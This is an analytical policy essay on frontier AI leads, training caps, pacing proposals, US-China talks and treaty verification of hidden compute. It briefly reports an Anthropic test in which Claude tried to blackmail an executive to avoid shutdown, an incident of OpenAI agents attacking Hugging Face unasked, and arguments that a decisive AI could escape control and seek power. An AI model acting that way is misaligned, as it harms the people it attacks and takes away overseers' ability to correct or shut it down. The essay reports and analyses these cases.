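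Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

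Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models. An earlier version had reportedly allowed 90 days of access, but lobbying shortened the period.

Thirty days is short compared with the four to seven months that developers have held some finished models before release. But if AI progress became ten times faster, 30 days would bring as much progress as ten months at the ordinary pace. Early access would then give the government a large advantage over everyone who had to wait.

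A model that a company never plans to release may not reach the government at all. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls undisclosed models an important loophole in the June policies. A group planning to seize power would have good reason to withhold its best model, unlike an ordinary company, which needs the revenue from eventually releasing it. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

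The programme also does not cover public models from China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit closed models voluntarily and that the rules explicitly do not restrict open models after their release. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them by mid-October. Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, know what they contain (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*).

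Critics doubt that the programme is voluntary. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. It received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company can safely refuse such a request after what happened to Anthropic. The organisation has long opposed Trump, but OpenAI's statement supports its main point.

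Government control over companies could also help someone in government seize power. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. A few weeks with a better model would probably do little to improve campaign advertisements, but could help a great deal in breaking into the other party's computers.

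On June 5 the administration also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Such limits are one of the few ways a supplier can refuse to help replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines, though a particular limit may be annoying or misguided.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, enforce rules against misuse and check for hidden loyalties. The executive order involves the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, but all three answer to the president. Neither Congress nor the courts have any role in deciding who gets early access.

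### Would a decisive AI obey its owner?

A state or company could hold the advantage only if its AI continued to obey it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to be decisive would be unusually likely to escape control, with unusually bad consequences. A system able to defeat the armed forces of every other great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. If it did escape control, no state or company would hold the advantage, though the AI itself might.

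They argue that, to be decisive, a system would have to outclass rival AI systems as well as armies, which is likely only if capabilities advance extremely fast. But such fast progress also leaves little time to adapt the methods that controlled earlier systems.

An AI that could provide a decisive military advantage would probably also have to pursue goals on its own. Developers might specify those goals badly, or the system might learn different ones during training. Many goals would give it a reason to acquire power, since power is useful for almost anything.

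This objection is strongest against a sudden military lead. In Sytsma's simulations of economic dominance, a lead without an intelligence explosion takes more than a decade to become very large, which would give its holder years to find and correct problems. Katzke and Futerman think such a slow path to a decisive advantage is less likely, because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread.

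A government might accept the danger if it feared a rival more. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build the system.

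Small changes to the example can reverse the choice. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, building is better for the United States only if its leaders consider Chinese dominance at least 44% as bad as a loss of control that threatens human survival. The choice also changes if a successful American project would have a 15% chance of letting a small group seize power at home, and leaders consider that outcome, Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad. Building would then end badly 23.5% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15), and holding back would be better.

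Defenders of a race can reply that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, may succeed in time. A developer several months ahead could spend some of that time on testing and still finish first. AI that speeds up other research might also speed up alignment research. Katzke and Futerman answer that a close race would give no developer such a lead, and that competition would push developers to move staff from safety to capabilities work.

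The evidence that alignment will succeed in time is thin. Amodei is optimistic, but only if companies and governments take the danger more seriously. In June 2026 he wrote that another year or two of current trends would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The company can learn from such failures while its models are too weak to do much harm, but it would not have that chance with a system that could overpower an army.

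Successful alignment would also make some coups easier, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly would obey an owner who wanted to overthrow the government. But the same plot could fail if the AI were misaligned. A comment on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to take power and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had their own goals, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves.

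Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This would protect against a coup better than simple obedience would. But someone would have to choose the principles, and if the developer did so in secret, other people could not tell them apart from a hidden loyalty.

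## Would limits on frontier training remove the prospect of a decisive lead?

A limit on frontier training could stop the leading developers from pulling further ahead, but most versions would let them keep their current lead. How much of it they keep depends on where governments set the limit and whether followers can still catch up below it. The best-known proposals of late 2026 would have American companies slow down while the US government keeps advanced chips from China. They aim to make development safer without giving up the American lead.

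### Four designs and their effect on a lead

Suppose a state called Leader has an unreleased model at level 10, its competitor, Rival, has one at level 4, and the best model anyone can download is at level 0. One level is the progress a developer makes in a month at the ordinary pace. Rival and the public models gain one level a month, while Leader gains two because AI speeds up its research. These numbers are hypothetical, but Leader's ten-month lead over public models falls in the middle of the seven to 13 months estimated earlier for the leading developers.

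The table shows Leader's lead after twelve months if everyone complies. A negative number means that Leader has fallen behind.

| Design | Lead over public models | Lead over Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 | 6 |
| No limit | 22 | 18 |
| Cap at the public frontier, existing models stay in use | 10 | 6 |
| Cap at the public frontier, owners shelve stronger models | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at the internal frontier, open releases continue | 0 | 0 |
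| Cap at the internal frontier, no new open releases | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone works at half speed | 16 | 12 |
| Only Leader stops | −2 | −6 |

A cap at the public frontier would ban training any model better than those the public can already download. It would not take away models that already exist, so Leader would keep its level-10 model and, unless someone published a stronger one, would remain ten levels ahead of the public. To remove the lead, Leader and Rival would have to shelve every model above level 0, including those they sell to customers. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days in June 2026. A cap that removed the lead would require something similar of every leading developer for as long as it lasted.

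A cap at the internal frontier would let everyone train up to level 10. Rival would get there after six months and the public models after ten, so the lead would disappear without anyone giving up a model. Real followers might take longer, because they cannot distil a model that the leading developer keeps to itself. If a chip shortage halved their rate of progress, the public models would take 20 months. Regulators would also have to rely on developers to tell them where the internal frontier is.

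If everyone worked at half speed, Leader's lead over public models would still grow from ten levels to 16, because Leader would still be twice as fast as everyone else. If all three had started out equally fast, the slowdown would leave the gap at ten levels, but the followers would need twice as long to cover those ten levels.

If Leader alone stopped, Rival would catch up after six months and be six levels ahead after twelve. The table probably overstates this danger, because followers would have nothing to imitate above level 10 and would have to make further advances on their own. If Leader instead slowed to half its usual speed, it would gain one level a month, the same as Rival, and could keep its six-level lead indefinitely.

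### How a cap could freeze the existing inequality

A cap at the internal frontier would make countries equal in AI capability only if capability keeps spreading below the cap. If governments also banned new open-weight releases, Rival could still train its way up to level 10, but countries without AI developers would remain at level 0. They would then be ten levels behind two states instead of one.

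Governments have good reason to consider banning open releases, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a CAISI test that used a common jailbreaking technique to make plainly malicious requests. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 went along with 94% of them, while the American models tested went along with 8%. A ban would keep future models of this kind away from criminals, but it would also make most governments depend on a few suppliers who could cut them off.

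Open releases might dwindle even without a ban. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington would examine whether the makers of prominent Chinese open-weight models had stolen American companies' intellectual property, and that it could sanction them if so, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He added that the administration supports open-source models. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models proprietary. If they all did so under a cap, the public frontier would stop advancing.

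A permanent cap without diffusion would also freeze the lead, giving Leader the years it needs to build satellites, interceptors and submarines. A nuclear-armed rival would see the construction and could respond, but a smaller state with much weaker AI might not be able to. Governments could prevent this by attaching a sharing rule to the cap, such as requiring the owner of any model at the cap to license it to other governments after six months. Those other governments would still need the owner's continued cooperation unless they had the weights.

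### What a training cap leaves free

Developers can make AI more useful without a larger training run. They can find better algorithms, tune existing models further, run them on more chips, write better agent software (the programs that let a model use tools and split up long tasks), or get people to adopt AI faster. The table compares how three kinds of cap would affect each of these methods.

| Source of progress | Cap on the largest training run | Cap on all research compute | Cap on tested capability |
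|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Leaves free | Slows | Limits |
| Further tuning | Leaves free, unless it counts towards the run | Slows | Limits, if testers repeat the tests |
| More inference compute | Leaves free | Leaves free | Depends on the test |
| Agent software | Leaves free | Slows a little | Depends on the test |
| Faster deployment | Leaves free | Leaves free | Leaves free |

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on computing over time. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of four a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, a developer under the same ceiling could build after one year what would once have cost four times as much, and after two years what would have cost 16 times as much. In Amodei's stylised example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks a model solves, so a fourfold fall in cost adds about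 12 points a year. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by three-quarters every year.

A cap on all research compute would limit a developer more than a cap on its largest single training run, because researchers need chips to discover algorithms as well as to train models. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". A cap on only the largest run might even speed up algorithm research, since the developer could use the spare chips for thousands of small experiments.

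GLM-5.3 showed that further tuning can matter as much as a new base model. A cap that counted only base-model training would have missed all of its gains in cyber capability. Its developer was not one of the leaders, so this gap in the rules would benefit followers as well.

Agent software can raise a model's success rate without changing its weights. If a model completes each step of a 20-step task 90% of the time, it will finish the whole task 12% of the time. If the software can recognise a failed step and have the model retry it once, with an independent 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82% of the time. A model that is safely below a capability cap when regulators test it could therefore exceed the cap a year later with better agent software.

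If limits barred companies from training on some of their chips, those chips could run more copies of existing models. This would make computing power, the resource in which the United States has its largest lead, more important. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay for Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine units of AI computing power for every one in China. If China used half its chips for research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to deploy AI and China would have half a unit. Parrack therefore estimates that the United States would have 17 times as much computing power for deployment.

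The estimate falls to 15 to one if three American companies each match China's research, and to 13 to one if one company does but the overall ratio is seven to one, a ratio closer to most estimates. Even 13 to one would be a large inequality between states with equally good models. A training cap would not prevent a state from gaining economic dominance through wider use of AI. That state might not be the United States, though. Anthropic thinks China could more than make up for weaker models by deploying AI faster at home and persuading other countries to adopt its cheaper systems.

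### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so. It does not mean stopping training. His reasons for pacing include the acceleration of AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

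His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

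Until that last step succeeds, Amodei wants any slowdown by the democracies to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (as quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the democracies slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He presents this as nearly certain, but turning a lead in drone software into military dominance would still require factories, and nuclear deterrence would remain in place.

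On this view, a country with a lead can use it to slow down and work on safety. With a lead of six months, American companies could stop for six months, or work at half China's pace for a year, and end up level. But Amodei also writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger. Most measurements in 2026 put open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, three to eight months behind. Even allowing for unreleased American models, the lead is probably too short to provide that extra year or two, especially as Chinese developers have unreleased models too.

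The United States would also be unsure how long it could pause without losing its lead. If officials believed the lead was eight months when it was three, a six-month pause would leave American companies three months behind. Theft could eliminate the time available for a pause. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and research secrets, and adds that the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state.

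Anthropic's paper on 2028, published four months before Amodei's essay, calls for tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It says these measures might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which is almost exactly the year or two that Amodei later wanted for safety work. Taken together, the two documents recommend building a bigger lead and then using some of it for that work.

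In its paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects the contest to continue even if one side gains such a lead. But it also warns that a close contest would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. That is a reason to want a larger lead even if no lead would be decisive. Anthropic would profit from most of the policies it recommends, because they restrict its competitors.

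Parrack argues that the United States can exercise more restraint than Amodei's budget implies, because its main advantage is in chips rather than in how many months ahead it is. By his estimate, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with about 29% of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where Leader halves its speed and keeps its whole lead.

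Amodei's limit matters only if American companies would have to go slower than Chinese ones to be safe. They might have to, because the safe pace depends on how quickly researchers learn to control the models, and that pace could be slower than China's.

If China pooled its chips and the United States could not, a case Parrack considers, the gap between individual projects would narrow but probably not close, since Google alone owns more AI computing power than all of China can use. He also suggests that keeping a steady pace might lose no time overall, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release in 2026. This is plausible for a careless company, but one that has avoided such accidents would save less time.

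### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit independent evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development in general. To limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, it would require a company that finishes training a new frontier model to wait before using that model to help build the next one.

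Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Six weeks is about half the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December, so the delay is not trivial if Anthropic's competitors keep working.

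The waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can continue to use the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waits 14 days loses a little over two days of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses 15. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are seven days and 45 days. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when each model greatly accelerates work on the next, which is also when a runaway lead is most likely.

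The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer to slow frontier AI development hopelessly small. He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second he thinks 85 is closer.

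Häggström assumes, and considers it optimistic, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous point. Under Anthropic's own version, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them. Under the legal version, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which approaches the extra time Amodei asked for in September. The legal version would therefore be a serious measure, while Anthropic's mostly tests whether a company can keep such a promise.

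In Anthropic's wording, the wait applies to each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities". Under a law with the same wording, a follower whose new model only caught up with the leaders would not have to wait, so the rule would slightly narrow the lead. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, which could use their best models immediately if they reached the frontier.

In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic using its best model for its own frontier research (quoted in Willison, 2026). He considers this the opposite of the safe path because it advances the frontier and increases the imbalance of power. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should prevent its own staff from using it.

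Howard would rather open self-improvement to everyone than slow it down. But his argument suggests a stricter speed limit, under which a developer could not use a model for research until outsiders could use it too. Developers would lose their private head start in research tools, though not their advantage in chips. They might also release dangerous models sooner so that they could use them for research.

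### The critics

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump in opposing a slowdown. The title fairly describes what happens when one side stops and the other continues at the same speed. It fits Amodei's proposal less well, because the size of the lead would limit the slowdown and Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips. Hal Brands, a historian of foreign policy, takes a position between the two. His *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026) argues that any American pause or slowdown must come with serious efforts to secure reciprocal Chinese restraint.

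Other critics question whether the lead is worth protecting. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. In one of his examples, the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it creates a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim cannot detect or recover from.

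If Bauschard is right, a cap on general capability would be poorly targeted. It would hold back medicine and mathematics along with cyber weapons, and it would not affect factories or alliances. But he offers no way to train a model that is excellent at programming and poor at hacking, and a regulator who waits for a specific dangerous capability to appear may act only after its owner has used it.

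Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems would obey the Chinese state if it built them. Amodei could answer that both dangers are real and that planners have to allow for each. He does say that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about those risks, and doubts that American companies are taking care to prevent them.

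A large American lead might also provoke the conflict it is meant to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the American advantage became lasting. This risk counts against the plan to build a lead of 12 to 24 months, even if its holder intended to use it responsibly.

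In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to who would set the limit. He agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, two of Amodei's main competitors, responded favourably to the plan. A leading company has an obvious interest in a cap at the internal frontier, especially if followers cannot easily reach it.

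Commentators in China raised the same suspicion about Anthropic's call in June for a conditional pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before, at a valuation near $1 trillion. When Amodei announced the speed limit in November, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, so investors evidently did not expect the limit to cost the company much. This is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies design the limit, though it does not show that Amodei is insincere.

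### What China would accept

Beijing rejected Amodei's September plan within days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". In the essay, Amodei asks Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of datacentres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

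The worked example supports this complaint. If Leader voluntarily halves its speed and uses export controls to halve Rival's, its advantage over Rival still doubles in twelve months, from six levels to twelve, just as it does when everyone agrees to work at half speed. Rival therefore has no reason to be grateful for Leader's restraint.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib conclude that China will never agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but an equal slowdown would still have unequal results. China would have more reason to accept a cap at the internal frontier that left it free to catch up. In the example, such a cap brings the two states level after six months.

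American officials would find that design hard to accept. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and he thought the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss AI at all (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China finds any design that preserves this lead unacceptable, while removing it is unattractive to the United States unless American leaders come to fear uncontrolled AI more than Chinese parity.

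China may care less about the frontier than this suggests. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that it is a mistake to assume China shares the American fixation on having the very best model. China blocks American AI services, and as of April it had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. It has apparently accepted short-term shortages to help its own chipmakers. If Lohn is right, a training cap would do China little harm, and China could still compete in manufacturing and deployment, which the cap would not restrict.

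### Where policy stands

No agreement between the United States and China limits AI training. At the May summit, the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting those models. The protocol might limit misuse, but it would not affect one state's lead over another.

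Pressure for stronger measures has come mainly from people inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends that the government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

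Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump regards AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays dominant, while Congress remains divided and inactive. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that a slowdown needs a standard that all the companies accept, a way to check compliance, and a government that makes the rules binding and eventually takes them abroad. Trump had shown no interest in having the government play that role, and some lawyers think he could use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating among themselves.

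The companies have not settled the standard for a pacing agreement either. Leicht asks whether it should limit a model's capabilities, a developer's use of computing power, or how a developer divides resources between serving customers and building new systems. Each limit would still allow different kinds of progress, so the agreement's effect on the lead would depend largely on which limit the companies chose.

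The White House has since moved somewhat towards oversight. In the autumn it issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments began setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack, but it does not oblige either side to train less.

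International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in early October Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but called greater cooperation with China desirable. Meanwhile, policies that preserve the American lead have advanced further than those that would restrain it. The new licensing rule for chips in foreign datacentres took effect in November, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three more chip measures that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

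Beijing's position may change too. Singer thinks its hostile reaction reflected the state of relations with Washington, and that it could soften if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Anthropic has repeatedly said that its support for a pause depends on other countries also stopping. In June it said it would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said a week later that he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei's two statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is not achievable for now. Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent", and it is not yet clear what inspectors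 could technically check.

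## Would an agreement make secret training more rewarding?

An agreement to stop frontier training would make secret training more rewarding. A developer's lead normally grows only by the difference between its progress and its rivals', but if the rivals stopped, it would grow by all the progress the developer made. A project that has to hide would usually be slow, though, so the size of its lead would depend on how long it stayed hidden and how soon the others could start again.

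### What a violator gains

Suppose all sides start level. A violator works in secret at speed *v*, where 1 is the ordinary pace of a leading developer. Its rivals discover the project after *m* months and need another *r* months to restart. Without an agreement, the rivals would have worked at speed *u* the whole time.

lead under an agreement = *v*(*m* + *r*)

lead without one = (*v* − *u*)(*m* + *r*)

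The agreement therefore improves the violator's position by *u*(*m* + *r*), which is the progress its rivals gave up. In the table, *u* is 1 and restarting takes three months. The entries are in months of ordinary progress and are negative when the violator is behind. The last column covers the same 15 months as the "found after 12 months" column.

| Violator's speed | Found after 3 months | Found after 12 months | Found after 24 months | No agreement, after 15 months |
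|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 | −13.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.8 | −11.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 13.5 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 54 | 15 |

A half-speed project that would have fallen seven and a half months behind in an open race ends up seven and a half months ahead under an agreement. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest for a state that expects to lose an open race, because a state that would win one can get ahead without cheating.

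Most secret projects would probably belong in the top rows. Under Cotra's square-root formula for research speed, a project with a tenth of the usual researchers and a hundredth of the usual chips would work at about 3% of the ordinary pace. Even at a quarter of the ordinary pace, a violator would have to hide for 25 months to build a seven-month lead. Seven months is the low end of the estimated lead that today's leading developers have over the public frontier.

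A slow violator would also lose its lead after the others restarted. If it was 3.8 months ahead and stayed at a quarter of its rivals' speed, they would catch up in five months. But once discovered, it would no longer need to hide and could move the project onto all its chips. If it then matched its rivals' speed, it would keep the lead.

The table assumes a steady speed, so it would understate the violator's lead if better models made its research faster. If the violator started at quarter speed and its speed doubled with every six months' worth of ordinary progress, it would be 4.9 months ahead after 15 months instead of 3.8, and 13 months ahead after 27 months instead of 6.8. A delay in detection would then leave its rivals much further behind.

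### Disarmed states that stay ready to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, saw a similar problem with abolishing nuclear weapons, which would leave the people who know how to build them. He compared a disarmed nuclear power to Switzerland, which in his view does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. To judge whether a country "has" the bomb, he argued, we need to know how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which has already made some, might need a few weeks.

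Cheating would also be easy. Schelling wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so every responsible government would have to assume that others had kept some. He expected about a dozen countries to have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons, and targets picked in advance to stop others from rebuilding theirs. He thought "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" because whoever got the first few weapons could coerce or attack everyone else.

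States that stopped training AI would be in a similar position. They would still have their engineers, chips and saved copies of unfinished models, so they could resume work within days. A finished model is as easy to hide as plutonium. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file, for example, fits on a portable drive. Training a new model is much harder to hide because it takes so many chips and so much electricity.

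The first few nuclear weapons would also be worth more than an AI lead of a few months, because they can destroy several cities, whereas the AI lead would probably not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The urge to strike first should therefore be weaker with AI than with nuclear weapons, unless leaders expect a very fast intelligence explosion.

Schelling thought readiness to rearm might also deter cheating, if each state made clear it would promptly match any rearmament. He suggested that states facing a crisis might agree to rebuild small arsenals together, under existing inspections. An analysis published by Brookings (2012), which does not oppose abolition, recommends clear rules on how major powers could rearm after a violation.

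An AI agreement could contain a similar rule, allowing all other parties to resume training as soon as inspectors confirm a breach. If this cut the restart time from three months to two weeks, a violator progressing at half speed and discovered after a year would lead by 6.3 months instead of 7.5. The reduction is modest because most of the lead builds up before anyone discovers the breach.

### What public models change

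Downloadable models increase the number of states that could break out. Suppose an agreement caps training at level 10, where a level is a month of ordinary progress, and a state with no leading developers can gain half a level a month in secret. If the state can download a level-10 model, it reaches level 13 after six months. If the best public model is at level 0, the state needs 20 months just to reach the cap. The strongest powers gain little from downloading a level-10 model, because they already have models at the cap.

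Public models at the cap limit how far a violator can get ahead of everyone else. If the cap were level 10 and a great power secretly reached level 13, countries without developers would be three levels behind with a public model, instead of 13. They could also start catching up from level 10 if they had chips and people who knew how to train a model.

A downloaded model helps a violator most when post-training can improve it greatly, as Z.ai's did with GLM-5.3. The violator can then skip pretraining, the largest and most conspicuous part of the work. An agreement that leaves strong open-weight models in circulation therefore needs a separate limit on modifying them, much lower than the limit on training new ones.

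### Counting chips and capping training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a draft treaty with such a limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and inspect each other. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

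- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility open to inspection.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few private individuals. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to complete a forbidden training run, using the draft's assumptions about chip speed. It also shows when the authorities aim to have registered clusters of each size.

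| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would find clusters of most sizes at about the time those clusters could first break the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a violator that only just broke the cap would gain little. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much compute, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the cap. A violator training from scratch with known methods would need a far larger run, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP or more, to get ahead of the models everyone can already use. The low cap therefore gives inspectors extra time before a violation becomes dangerous.

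Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a datacentre with 10,000 or more H100s. Ten thousand of these chips draw about seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues expect sites of that size to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Chips that have already left the legal market are a more serious problem. If 1% of the smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate for China escaped registration, a violator would have about 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months.

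Modifying a public model would take even fewer chips. A hundred hidden H100s could reach ten times the post-training limit in 117 days. Limited memory provides some protection, because 16 H100s hold only 1.28 terabytes and could not load Kimi K3 without compressing it. A hundred have about five times the memory needed to hold it, although training needs much more memory than running the model.

### How better algorithms shrink the hiding place

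A violator needs fewer chips every year if researchers keep finding better methods. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year. A capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today takes 117 H100s running for 100 days. At that rate, it would take 39 after one year and 13 after two, which is below the limit for unmonitored clusters. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under that limit after about six years.

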